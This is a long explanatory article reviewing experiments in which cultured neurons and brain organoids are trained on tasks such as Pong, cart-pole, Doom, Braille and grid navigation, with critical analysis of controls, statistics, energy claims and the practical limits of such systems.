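Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They challenge the original paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons can display "intelligent and sentient behavior", and defend other scientists' negative reaction as legitimate.

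In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues reply that they used these words in a technical sense and took care not to oversell the work. They concede that their introduction left out earlier studies the critics had listed, and blame a lack of space. They propose that future papers include glossaries. They do not discuss how well the cultures played.

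Two years later, Khajehnejad and colleagues, who include Kagan, responded to the criticism of the cultures' performance by arguing that the cultures should be judged by how little practice they needed. They let three standard reinforcement learning programs play 70 rallies each, about as many as a culture plays in one session. Under this limit, the cultures achieved more hits per rally than the programs. With further training, the programs that learned from images of the game overtook the cultures. This supports the claim that the cultures learn quickly, but the criticism of their final level of play still stands.

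### Balancing a pole

The cart-pole task is a standard problem in control engineering. A pole is hinged upright to a cart and falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. The task is a harder test than simplified Pong in one respect, because a player with no skill still hits nearly half the balls in Pong but cannot keep the pole up for long.

The Braingeneers team at UC Santa Cruz gave this task, with a simulated cart and pole, to organoids grown from mouse cells. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, reported the work in Cell Reports in February 2026. Each organoid was about the size of a peppercorn, according to Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*.

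The organoids received training pulses chosen either adaptively, with the team's software favouring patterns that had worked before, or at random, regardless of performance. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports a success rate of 46% with adaptive training and 4.5% with random training.

Random training was a control because it also stimulated the organoids. If pulses helped merely by making the tissue more active, random pulses should have helped too. The large gap suggests that the pattern of the pulses mattered. Even with the better training, the organoids failed more often than they succeeded.

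The design also avoids a problem with DishBrain's Pong experiment, which delivered feedback during the game, so the pulses might have directly influenced the paddle's next movements. A reader who works in the field notes, in a comment on Cognitive Wonderland's post, that the Santa Cruz team instead trained the organoids when they were not doing the task. Any effect of training then has to persist in the tissue until it next controls the cart. The same reader praises the team for choosing electrodes after mapping which cells were active and how they were connected, whereas DishBrain used a fixed layout.

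The university calls the experiment the first rigorous demonstration of goal-directed learning in brain organoids. The claim is limited to organoids because flat cultures had already learned from feedback. Robbins told Science News that the organoids did not retain the skill for long.

### Speech, equations and Braille

Other experiments use reservoir computing, which requires less of the tissue because only the software has to learn. The best-known example is Brainoware, an Indiana University system built around a human brain organoid (Cai et al., *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, 2023).

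In one of its tasks, usually called speech recognition, the system had to identify which of eight people was pronouncing Japanese vowels, not recognise words. Guessing would be right about one time in eight. *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing*, a review, reports an accuracy of 78.0%, plus or minus 5.2 percentage points. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, another review, adds that accuracy was about 51% before training.

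That increase makes Brainoware hard to classify. In a pure reservoir, the increase would come entirely from the software. But the second review describes changes in the organoid's functional connectivity (which parts tend to be active together). The organoid received no feedback on which answers were correct, so if the tissue contributed to the improvement, it did so because repeated stimulation made its responses easier to tell apart. This would be plasticity, but different from learning to pursue a goal.

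Brainoware's second task was to predict a chaotic equation called the Hénon map. In its standard form, the equation is:

x(n+1) = 1 - 1.4 x(n)² + 0.3 x(n-1)

Each new value depends on the square of the last value and on the value before that. A readout that only adds up weighted inputs cannot calculate a square, and it cannot use the earlier value unless something stores it. An organoid can help with both because its responses are nonlinear and continue after the input ends. The prediction scored 0.8233. If this score is R², the usual measure for regression, a perfect prediction would score 1 and the system accounted for about 82% of the variation.

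Ward-Cherrier's group at Bristol used human organoids to recognise Braille letters. A touch sensor recorded each letter, software converted the recording into electrical pulses for the organoid, and a classifier identified the letter from the organoid's response. The group reports an average accuracy of 61% with one organoid and 83% when it combined the responses of three. The organoids received no feedback, so the result is evidence that their responses carried information about the letters, but it is not evidence that they learned.

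The higher score also doesn't show that three organoids process information better than one. Three organoids provide three times as many recordings, and they may make different errors that partly cancel out. To find out which of these matters, the group could record the same number of signals from one organoid as from three.

Software does most of the learning in some tasks that look like behaviour. *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing* lists a pathfinding experiment by Yuichiro Yada and colleagues in which a flat culture of neurons completed its path. The experiment used FORCE learning, which continually adjusts the software readout's weights until the output matches a target, so the connections between the neurons need not change in any useful way.

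In the Dresden group's experiment with handwritten digits, a decoder could tell zeros from ones using a culture's signals before the culture received any feedback. This is good evidence that a culture can turn an image into usable signals. The evidence that a culture can learn to do this better is weak, because the small gain with feedback appeared with only one encoding and in the best of many sessions on one culture.

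### Does the tissue retain what it learns?

In DishBrain's feedback experiment, each culture played three sessions a day for three days, and scores did not change significantly across the days. Kagan and colleagues write that the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time. They suggest this is because they used cortical cells, which they do not consider specialised for long-term memory, and that other cell types or more complex tissue might do better. Another possibility is that the cultures' spontaneous activity between sessions overwrites what they have learned.

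A culture could retain something from earlier sessions even if it starts each one at its original level of performance. Psychologists measure "savings", the extra speed with which a person relearns forgotten material. An experimenter could do the same with neurons by timing how long a culture takes to reach a given score in each session, and comparing it with cultures of the same age that have never played. The comparison is needed because a culture might learn faster simply by maturing.

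Organoids have some of the cellular machinery for memory. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks necessary for basic learning and memory*, Alam El Din and colleagues (2025) looked for this machinery in organoids without giving them a task. The team found synapses and the receptors for the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory chemicals. It also found activity in genes that neurons switch on soon after strong stimulation and that animals need to form lasting memories.

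The team then applied theta-burst stimulation, short groups of rapid pulses repeated several times a second, which neuroscientists have long used to change synapses in slices of animal brain. Some connections became stronger and others weaker, both briefly and long-term, which in this field often means an hour or more rather than weeks. The title's phrase "building blocks" is accurate because these changes are necessary for ordinary learning but not sufficient. A stronger connection is useful only if it improves some behaviour.

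The main experiments can be sorted by what they show about the tissue:

| Experiment | Tissue | Transforms a signal | Changes during the experiment | Retains a learned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braille (Bristol) | Human organoids | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Speakers and equations (Cai and colleagues) | Human organoids | Yes | Probably, without feedback on answers | Not shown |
| Handwritten digits (Dresden) | Flat culture | Yes | Weak evidence | Not shown |
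| Pong (Kagan and colleagues) | Flat mouse and human cultures | Yes | Yes, by a small amount | No robust evidence |
| Cart-pole (Robbins and colleagues) | Mouse organoids | Yes | Yes, with adaptive training | Not for long |
| Theta-burst stimulation (Alam El Din and colleagues) | Human organoids | Not tested on a task | Yes, in connections | No skill involved |

### Has anyone repeated the results?

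More than one laboratory has found that feedback can change how cultured neurons behave. Schottlender and colleagues credit Shahaf and Marom with demonstrating this first, two decades before DishBrain. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes another case, DeMarse's flight simulator, in which cultures controlled an aircraft's pitch and roll and became better at keeping it stable. The claim that DishBrain was first is therefore defensible only for a narrower achievement, such as a goal-directed task with tighter controls. The DishBrain team considers the earlier demonstrations less robust.

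The Pong result has less independent support. Khajehnejad and colleagues analysed data from the same system, and most of them had also worked on the original paper. Their study adds detail about what happened in those cultures but cannot show whether another laboratory would get the same result. Cortical Labs has since connected neurons to the shooting game Doom, but this is also its own work, and the setup includes a machine-learning program.

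The Dresden group is independent of the company and used similar feedback on a CL1, but with a different task and only one culture. The Santa Cruz experiment supports the broader idea that suitable stimulation can train neural tissue, though it used a different tissue, task and training method. The two research communities also overlap, since Mohammed Mostajo-Radji of UC Santa Cruz is an author of the cart-pole paper and, with Kagan, of the review by Patel and colleagues.

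The speaker recognition, Braille and cart-pole scores each come from a single group. To replicate the Pong result directly, an outside laboratory would need to use the same kinds of tissue, feedback and controls, choose its main measure in advance, and analyse the results by culture instead of by session. This should be easier than it was in 2022 because laboratories can now buy or rent standard units.

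## How much do the neurons contribute, and do they beat software?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video in which 200,000 human neurons on a chip played Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character wandered, fired its weapon and died often. A company scientist says in the video that the cells play "a lot like a beginner". Software was learning the game at the same time as the cells, so any improvement could have come from either.

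### Which parts of the Doom player were alive?

Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system for a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, an article for the trade magazine R&D World, used Cole's code and notes to work out which part does what:

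| Part | What it does | Living or silicon | Can it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Summarises the screen and the distances to nearby objects | Silicon | Yes |
| Learning algorithm | Chooses how to stimulate the neurons | Silicon | Yes |
| Neurons | Respond to the stimulation with spikes | Living | The question at issue |
| Readout | Turns spike counts into a move | Silicon | Yes |
| Reward program | Scores what happens in the game | Silicon | No, its rules are fixed |

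The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes small adjustments towards choices that earned more reward. The neurons sit between two pieces of software that can both learn.

Cognitive Wonderland questions whether the neurons are needed. The algorithm sends commands to the tissue through eight channels, and the game accepts seven actions: four directions of movement, two turns and an attack. An algorithm that can choose among eight signals could choose among seven actions directly. On this view, the tissue is an unreliable game controller, and the software has to learn the game despite it.

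### Switching off the signal

Cole raised a related problem in his own notes, writing that the readout "tends to start becoming a policy head". This means it may start choosing moves itself instead of translating the cells' activity. For example, a readout could earn some reward by learning to keep turning and shooting regardless of what the cells do.

He therefore added a test for this, called ablation. A user can leave the neurons' signal intact, replace it with random numbers or set it to zero. The system should play equally well in all three modes if the readout doesn't use the neurons' signal, while a score that drops sharply without the real signal means the readout was using it.

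Buntz objected that nobody had yet shown that the neurons could "carry the policy instead of just riding along", then tried the ablations himself without any neurons. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes 451 runs on a rented graphics processor and 150 on a laptop. Rewards started at -1,000, and he counted any run above -600 as a breakthrough. On the graphics processor, 27% of runs with the intact signal were breakthroughs, compared with 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. The best scores were -100, -330 and -380 respectively. The character never killed anything, so a higher score meant surviving longer.

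The 451 runs came from only 15 random starting points. Some starting points produced rapid improvement, while others produced none in any mode. The percentages are therefore less certain than they would be if the runs were independent.

Buntz concludes that the system is not just software presented as living tissue, and his runs do show that the readout needs a meaningful signal. But the "intact" signal in these runs also came from software, so the system improved with no living cells in it. This shows that the software can learn through a non-living substitute, which gives more reason to doubt the neurons' role.

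Even with living cells, ablation would show only whether performance depends on the tissue's signal, not whether the tissue learns. The readout receives information about the game through the tissue, so blocking that signal should hurt performance in either case.

The project's documentation offers better evidence. According to Cognitive Wonderland, it reports that the reward kept improving after the team froze the encoder so it could no longer learn. The statement gives no figures and mentions only the encoder. If the readout was still learning, that could explain the improvement. A stronger test would freeze both and compare cultures that receive real feedback with cultures that receive the same pulses in an order unrelated to their play.

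Finding out whether the cells are useful requires a separate comparison, between the whole system and the algorithm controlling the game directly. Scientific American states that the combined system outperformed the algorithm alone, but gives no scores, and Cognitive Wonderland's author found no such comparison. Even if the combined system did better, that would not prove that the neurons learned, because a fixed network of random connections can also make an algorithm's job easier, as reservoir computing shows. The comparison should therefore also include a version of the system with an electronic network of that kind in place of the tissue.

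### A task where only the tissue can change

In the grid-world study by Zhou and colleagues, a simulated agent follows a smell to food. The study largely avoids the problem of separating the neurons' contribution from the software's, because the encoder and decoder stay fixed throughout each trial. If the agent improves, either the culture has changed or the improvement is due to chance.

In the first of the study's two stages, the team tested 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings on 16 cultures, in single episodes of 30 moves. The team used the results to narrow the options for five of the six settings, which left 64 combinations. In the second stage, five new cultures played one episode of 150 moves, and another five played five episodes of 30 moves with two-minute rests between them. Twelve combinations consistently beat the baselines.

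The clearest measure of learning is what the team calls agreement, the proportion of moves that match the odour reading. The correct move is left when the smell is strongest on the left, forward when it is strongest ahead, and right otherwise. An agent choosing at random would be correct a third of the time. These are the results for the cultures that played five episodes:

| Group | Agreement in episode 1 | Agreement in episode 5 | Average change per episode |
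|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by score | 0.39 | 0.53 | +0.033 |
| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.44 | +0.018 |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.42 | +0.016 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.16 | -0.012 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.09 | +0.005 |
| Top 1% with the decoder rearranged | 0.32 | 0.29 | -0.007 |

Agreement in the top 1% rose unevenly. It fell to 0.33 in the second episode and had only returned to 0.39 by the fourth, so the overall gain depends on the fifth. Agreement in the top 5% improved less, but more gradually.

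In the no-cells control, the team ran the game on chips that held nutrient liquid but no neurons. Agreement stayed near 0.1, so electrical interference between the electrodes cannot explain the result. This is oddly far below a third, possibly because the decoder had almost no spikes to compare and kept choosing the same move, which left the agent stuck facing the wrong way. If so, the control rules out a fault in the electronics but does not measure how well an untrained, active culture would do.

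The rearranged-decoder control replays recordings from the top group but assigns the chip's three regions to different moves, so spikes in the "left" region might count as "forward". If the culture had learned to respond to each reading in the right region, this change should remove its advantage, and on average it did.

However, that average had to fall. There are six ways to assign three moves to three regions. Whichever region was most active on a given step, exactly two of the six assignments pair it with the correct move. The six agreement scores therefore always add up to 2, and the average of the five wrong assignments is:

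(2 - 0.53) / 5 = 0.29

This is the figure in the table. It follows from the top group's score and so provides no independent evidence.

When the team tested the wrong assignment that swapped only left and right, agreement still rose by 0.022 per episode, about two-thirds of the original trend. Zhou and colleagues explain that most of what the cultures learned concerned the forward move. The proportion of forward moves that were correct also increased, so the cultures were learning when to go forward, not just doing it more often. They learned much less about which way to turn.

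The food was also in the same positions in every episode, so a culture could have developed a habit that suited only that layout. New layouts in the final episode would have tested for this.

### Does choosing the top 1% inflate the result?

Selecting the top 1% almost certainly inflates the level of agreement. If agents chose each of 150 moves at random, their agreement would average 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the score depended only on agreement, the best 1% of a large group of these agents would average roughly 0.44, about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The real top group averaged 0.40 across its five episodes, so luck and selection could produce that average without any learning.

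The upward trend is harder to explain this way, because agents that choose at random are as likely to be lucky early as late. But cultures also drift. If each culture's responses wander over time, the runs with the highest total scores will tend to be those that wandered towards the correct moves, and the lowest-scoring runs those that wandered away from them. Selecting runs by score would then produce a rising top group and a falling bottom group, as in the table. Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall in the bottom group as adaptation unrelated to the task, which is close to this explanation.

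Their statistical test found a significant difference between the trends of the top and bottom groups, but this does not remove the problem because the team had already separated those groups by score.

Some evidence suggests that the settings themselves matter. The 12 successful combinations include every possible mix of three maximum frequencies, two pulse widths and two speeds of play, with everything else the same. If they had succeeded by chance, they would probably have been more scattered, unless the team chose these combinations by looking at average results for each setting. The researchers also report seeing learning again when they applied the best settings to different cultures in later sessions.

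The 64 shortlisted combinations came from different cultures, so their average result in the second stage would have been a fairer estimate. The agreement tables cover only the best and worst 1%, 5% and 10%. A better replication would run the 12 settings on new cultures and count every run. The improvement would probably be smaller than 0.39 to 0.53.

### The software they beat

Zhou and colleagues compared the cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning program that became well known in 2015 for playing Atari games. A DQN estimates how much future reward each available move will bring. It usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After each move, it adjusts its estimate towards a target:

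target = reward + γ × (highest estimate for the next step)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network estimates that going forward is worth 0.5. It goes forward and receives a reward of 0.1, and the best move from its new position is estimated at 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so the network raises its estimate for going forward.

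With the same number of moves to learn from, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single long episode and 1.25 times as much over five short ones. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much, respectively, as a baseline that replayed cultures' spontaneous activity.

These ratios mean that the cultures' average score was 18% or 25% higher than the software's. They don't show how often a culture would win, but some press reports misunderstood this. Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena* says that the cultures beat the software only 18% to 25% of the time.

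The team tuned the DQN extensively, testing about 9,500 configurations, but it was still a very small network, with eight units in its hidden layer (the layer between input and output). It also learned from each move only once, whereas DQNs usually store past moves and learn from them repeatedly to get more from limited practice.

A simpler program might have done better. The agent receives one of three readings and chooses one of three moves, so a program could learn the task with a table of nine numbers. Over 150 moves, it could update each number about 17 times on average. The researchers left out table-based methods and hand-written rules because, they argued, these cannot capture complex learning dynamics. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of learning network, but it means the study does not establish that cultures learn this task faster than the best available software.

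### Fewer tries or better results

The cultures' advantage was sample efficiency, meaning they improved more from the same amount of practice. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match the score the cultures reached in five episodes. With up to 200 times as much practice, the DQN levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum score. The cultures' scores were still rising when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off. In the earlier Pong comparison, too, some programs overtook the cultures with more training.

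Extra practice takes a program very little time. A culture needs 6 to 12 seconds per move, so 150 moves take 15 to 30 minutes, plus eight minutes of rest. A computer can run a simulated grid much faster, so it could complete four times as many episodes long before the culture had finished. Sample efficiency matters more when practice is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot that takes several seconds to try each movement and may break.

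The comparison also leaves out the roughly 4,000 hours of play the team used to find settings that let a culture learn in half an hour. Tuning the DQN similarly took thousands of trial runs. The team's search only has to be done once if the settings work on any new culture, but the advantage in sample efficiency largely disappears if each culture needs its own search.

Cortical Labs has also used neurons to guide a robot dog to a target. Xataka reports that the company has not published how many neurons took part, which sensors the robot used or how much training it needed. Without those details, it is unclear how much the neurons contributed, as with Doom.

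### Fifteen units working together

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1 units, at a conference on organoid intelligence in Washington. Thompson (2026) covered it in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*. Xataka lists the main results. In a symbol-recognition test, linking seven units raised accuracy from 80% to 99%. In a grid navigation task, a software agent (a DQN) earned 32% of the maximum score and the best single CL1 earned 40%. Several units deciding each move together earned 70%, and specialised groups nearly 80%.

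These are preliminary results from the company that sells the units. Xataka mentions a preprint but does not name it, but the Russian report *Учёные совершили прорыв в области создания объединенных в сеть компьютерных чипов* says no formal study has appeared. Without a paper explaining how the units combined their answers, it is impossible to tell how much the cultures themselves contributed to the gain.

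Simple voting could explain most of the improvement in symbol recognition. Suppose there are two possible symbols, each unit is right 80% of the time, and the units make their mistakes independently. A majority of seven is right whenever at least four are right:

| Units that are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8⁷ | 21.0% |
| 6 | 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 | 36.7% |
| 5 | 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² | 27.5% |
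| 4 | 35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ | 11.5% |
| At least 4 | Total | 96.7% |

Voting alone would therefore raise accuracy from 80% to 96.7%, even if the cultures did not communicate or learn anything further. With more than two symbols, wrong votes can be split among the incorrect symbols, so three correct votes can be enough to win. With four symbols that are equally easy to confuse and ties broken at random, accuracy would be 99.1%, which matches the reported result.

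Real units are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because some symbols are harder than others for every unit. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper about groups of small language models, notes that such correlation reduces the benefit of voting and can eliminate it. Suppose each unit is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the symbols and guesses between two options on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of seven is right only about 87% of the time. If the mistakes in HIVE were correlated like this, a simple vote would not reach 99%. The extra accuracy could come from useful interaction between the cultures, but it could also come from software that learned which units to trust on which symbols.

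The company could distinguish these possibilities by recording each unit separately and combining the answers afterwards. If the combined answers also reach 99%, linking the cultures added nothing beyond averaging.

Voting may also explain part of the gain in the grid task, since a group of units will choose the correct move more often than a typical member. Xataka reports the company's claim that nobody programmed the division of labour between units. But cultures differ in how they respond, so some would contribute more to one move than another even without coordinating.

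The headline claim that HIVE beat AI depends on which AI it faced, and Xataka says the company has not specified this. It may have been the eight-unit DQN that Zhou and colleagues tested, because 40% is 1.25 times 32%, the same ratio they found for that program over five episodes. If so, with enough practice it reaches about 75%, which is higher than the joint decisions and slightly lower than the specialised groups. A fairer test would set seven linked cultures against seven DQNs that also vote. Xataka quotes Ferrante Neri, a machine learning professor in Hong Kong who was not involved, as calling the results promising evidence of learning from limited experience and a first step towards navigation in the real world.

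### Do they save energy?

Cortical Labs suggested in a press release that its technology offers the Australian government "a practical alternative to energy-intensive AI expansion", according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. El Periódico's *Neuronas humanas convertidas en 'gamers'* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Hon Weng Chong claimed in an interview that a CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator.

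Measurements by Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, contradict this. They took 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, and almost all the readings were between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. A pocket calculator can run on a small solar cell or a button battery, neither of which could supply nearly 22.7 watts.

The claim may refer to the neurons alone. A human brain uses about 20 watts and has about 86 billion neurons. If cultured neurons use as much energy as the average neuron in a brain, 800,000 of them need:

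20 watts × 800,000 / 86,000,000,000 = about 0.0002 watts

Nearly all of the CL1's power goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive, so it draws slightly more power than a whole human brain while supporting about 1/100,000 as many neurons.

Feng Guo, who led the Brainoware work at Indiana University, told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times more power than the brain to match its computing power. His estimate is for whole brains. Nobody has shown that a culture on a chip has a proportional share of a brain's abilities, so the estimate cannot be applied to a CL1.

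Other comparisons use figures for actual machines. Levante-EMV's *Un centro de datos utiliza 16 millones de neuronas humanas vivas* (2026) compares a CL1, which uses about 30 watts, with an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, which uses up to 700 watts. These figures show only the rate at which each machine uses energy. To compare efficiency, we also need to know how much work each machine does and how long it takes.

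For conventional chips, engineers often measure efficiency in floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers) per second per watt. Zhou and colleagues explain that they cannot give this figure for a culture because neurons do not compute in separate arithmetic steps that could be counted. No one understands how neurons process information well enough to convert their activity into an equivalent number of operations, either.

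One way around this is to measure the energy each system needs to reach the same score on the same task. The grid world allows a rough estimate. A culture's session of five episodes lasts about 23 to 38 minutes, so at 22.7 watts it uses between 31,000 and 52,000 joules. The DQN has only a few dozen adjustable numbers. Even if a 50-watt laptop took a minute to run 1,000 episodes, it would use 3,000 joules, less than a tenth as much, and would reach a higher score. On this task, software probably uses less energy even though it needs more practice.

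The estimate also favors the culture because it ignores the energy needed to grow the cells and keep them alive between sessions. Unlike a computer, which can be turned off when nobody needs it, a CL1 has to run day and night, using about 98 kilowatt-hours over six months.

Larger tasks might favour neurons, since a bigger culture could perhaps do much more without needing much more life support, but so far this is only a hope. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), reporting on a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore, found no published benchmark comparing the rack's work with an ordinary server's.

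## What limits the size, lifespan and reach of these systems?

A bigger network of neurons might handle harder tasks, but nobody can yet grow a large one, keep it working for years and exchange detailed signals with all of it. Thick tissue starves without a blood supply. Human neurons mature slowly, cultures usually last only months, and each batch behaves differently. Electrodes reach only some of the cells. Each of these problems has partial remedies.

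### Why large organoids die at the core

Oxygen gets into an organoid by diffusion, the drift of molecules from where they are plentiful to where they are scarce. Cells near the surface use some of the oxygen before it can reach the cells further in. For a ball of tissue that uses oxygen at a steady rate, a standard formula gives the largest radius, R, at which oxygen still reaches the centre:

R = √(6DC / Q)

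Here D is how fast oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface, and Q is how fast the tissue uses it. Because of the square root, doubling the radius requires four times the oxygen concentration at the surface. Air is about one-fifth oxygen, so replacing it with pure oxygen would little more than double the radius, and that much oxygen damages cells.

FinalSpark's half-millimetre organoids, with around 10,000 neurons each, stay just inside the 300-micrometre radius that Tanveer and colleagues give as the limit. At the same density, an organoid 0.6 millimetres wide would hold about 17,000. A larger one can keep more cells alive, but only in its outer shell. If an organoid is 3 millimetres wide, the outermost 0.3 millimetres makes up this share of its volume:

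1 - (1.2 / 1.5)³ = 49%

About half the tissue would die. Researchers can avoid this by cutting organoids into thin slices, but that also cuts connections between neurons.

Blood vessels would be a better solution. Tanveer and colleagues explain that to grow them, a laboratory has to add vessel-lining cells and other supporting cells, and control their surroundings very precisely. Even then, vessels in a dish do little unless a pump pushes liquid through them.

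In 2025 Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University separately grew cortical tissue, deeper brain tissue and rudimentary blood vessels, then joined them into one organoid with 6 to 7 million neurons. The same year, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University joined four organoids that resemble successive stages of the pathway carrying sensation from the skin to the cortex. When the researchers stimulated the sensory end, activity spread along the chain.

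Fused organoids could give SBI a wider mix of cell types and a more brain-like route for signals. But both groups built theirs to study development and disease, so the results do not show whether fused tissue would learn a task better. Fusing organoids also worsens the oxygen problem unless the vessels work.

### Why the cells stay immature

Human neurons develop about as slowly in a dish as they do in a fetus. Zhou and colleagues allow 90 days for stem cells to become what they call mature neurons. These cells look like neurons and can fire, but they are not equivalent to those in an adult brain. Organoids need about nine months before their gene activity starts to resemble a newborn's.

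Young neurons have fewer and weaker connections than adult ones. GABA, a chemical that quiets adult neurons, can also excite young ones. With little to restrain it, activity tends to spread across the whole culture in bursts, which can mask the response to an input.

Laboratories can speed up development by adding astrocytes, supporting cells that help neurons form synapses, or by stimulating the tissue as it grows. Nobody yet knows how best to grow tissue for computing. Rickie Patani, the neuroscientist who oversees the cells at Cortical Labs' Singapore site, hopes to find out which neurons and supporting cells work best together and then mass-produce them. He described the plan in The Straits Times article *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed*.

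### What happens when a culture dies?

Cortical Labs says neurons in a CL1 last up to six months. Schottlender and colleagues report that FinalSpark's organoids last 2 to 12 weeks. Waste can build up in the liquid, microbes can get in, and cells can come loose from the chip. Technicians in Singapore feed the cells every three days. For long experiments, Tanveer and colleagues recommend a system that continually pumps in fresh liquid and removes waste.

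Human neurons can live for decades in the body, so six months is not a natural limit. In a 2025 preprint, Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard University reported keeping brain organoids alive for five years. Better life support could therefore make SBI systems last much longer, although the cultures would also have to keep responding usefully.

When a culture dies, anything it has learned is lost. Engineers can copy the weights of an artificial network to another machine in seconds, but they cannot measure every synapse in a culture or set the synapses of a new one to match. They cannot multiply a successful culture either, because neurons do not divide. Each replacement has to be grown from stem cells, so to avoid an interruption, a laboratory must start one about three months before the old culture fails.

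A team at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln claims that a CL1 culture remembered how to play the racing game Mario Kart after training on other tasks. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* describes this result as unpublished. The team used reservoir computing, which cut training from several days to a few minutes.

That method trains only the software, whose weights can be saved. The saved weights may have kept working simply because the culture still responded to the same inputs in the same way, without remembering anything about Mario Kart. Such stability would still be useful, because many cultures' responses drift. But the weights would probably not work on a replacement culture, whose neurons would be connected differently.

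### Why batches differ

Two cultures from the same stem cells can behave differently because their neurons settle in different places and form different connections. Schottlender and colleagues add that the method used to turn stem cells into neurons affects the properties of the whole culture. Tanveer and colleagues warn that the starting cell lines also accumulate mutations as they divide, so laboratories should check their quality and avoid lines that have divided too many times.

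Laboratories can reduce these differences by freezing a large stock of early cells and starting every batch from it. They can also map each culture's activity and choose electrodes to suit it, as the Santa Cruz team did before training its organoids. Mapping living tissue takes time, and the map becomes less accurate if the culture's activity changes.

Cortical Labs has tried combining cultures instead. According to Thompson, the company claims that individual cultures vary from day to day, but that HIVE, its system of 15 linked units, evens out the variation and keeps working if a unit fails. The cultures themselves don't become more alike, and the customer has to run several units.

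### Does a CL1 hold 200,000 neurons or 800,000?

Reports that the CL1 contains 800,000 neurons spread when it went on sale. Toohey (2025), in *Computer with 800,000 human neurons launches for $35,000*, credited the figure to the technology site New Atlas. More recent sources give a lower number. Cortical Labs' Doom video featured 200,000 neurons, and The Straits Times reported "at least 200,000" per unit after a tour with the company's chief executive. Al Bayan (2026), relaying an article in *Nature*, gives more than 200,000.

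The larger figure may have come from the 2022 Pong experiment, which used mouse cultures of about 800,000 cells. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* uses the number for that experiment rather than for the CL1. Or technicians may put about 800,000 cells on each chip, only some of which survive as neurons. The Cortical Labs product page gives no count. "At least 200,000" is the safest figure, since it would be true in either case.

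Uncertainty about the number of neurons per unit leads to a larger uncertainty in the total for a rack. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) describes its total as an estimate, calculated by multiplying 20 units by 800,000 neurons each. At 200,000 neurons per unit, the rack would hold 4 million.

### How much can the electrodes reach?

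Even the lower count leaves far more neurons than electrodes:

| System | Neurons | Electrodes | Neurons per electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1 | At least 200,000 | 59 | At least 3,400 |
| FinalSpark organoid | About 10,000 | 8 | About 1,250 |
| High-density chip from The Biological Computing Co | About 150,000 | 4,096 | About 37 |

An electrode usually picks up spikes only from cells within about a tenth of a millimetre, so the CL1's average of 3,400 neurons per electrode does not mean that each electrode records 3,400 neurons. Circles of that radius around all 59 electrodes would cover about 1.9 square millimetres, less than a quarter of the CL1's 8-square-millimetre grid. Most of the neurons can therefore affect the output only by influencing cells near an electrode. The same electrodes also deliver the input, so using more of them for stimulation can leave fewer for recording.

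Jacobs appears to be wrong that the CL1's grid is denser than the one used for Pong. The Pong system, DishBrain, ran on a commercial high-density chip with about 26,000 electrodes, roughly 1,000 of which could record at once. The CL1's electrode plate is much simpler.

High-density chips help with recording, but they don't necessarily let researchers send in more information. The Biological Computing Co, a San Francisco company, demonstrated its chip with a card game at a conference in Las Vegas. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a camera and software identified the cards, and the system sent their values to rat neurons through only two of the chip's 4,096 electrodes, varying the pulse length by card. An artificial network trained on about 300 recordings of the neurons' responses then determined whether to draw another card. To use more electrodes for input, engineers would also need to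 know which stimulation patterns produce distinct responses.

Because a flat chip touches only an organoid's underside, some groups make flexible electrode arrays that surround the tissue. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) cites one called kirigami electronics, after the Japanese art of cutting paper. It is a thin sheet with cuts that let it stretch into a basket around an organoid and record for long periods without flattening the tissue. But even an array that covers the whole surface cannot record individual cells deep inside.

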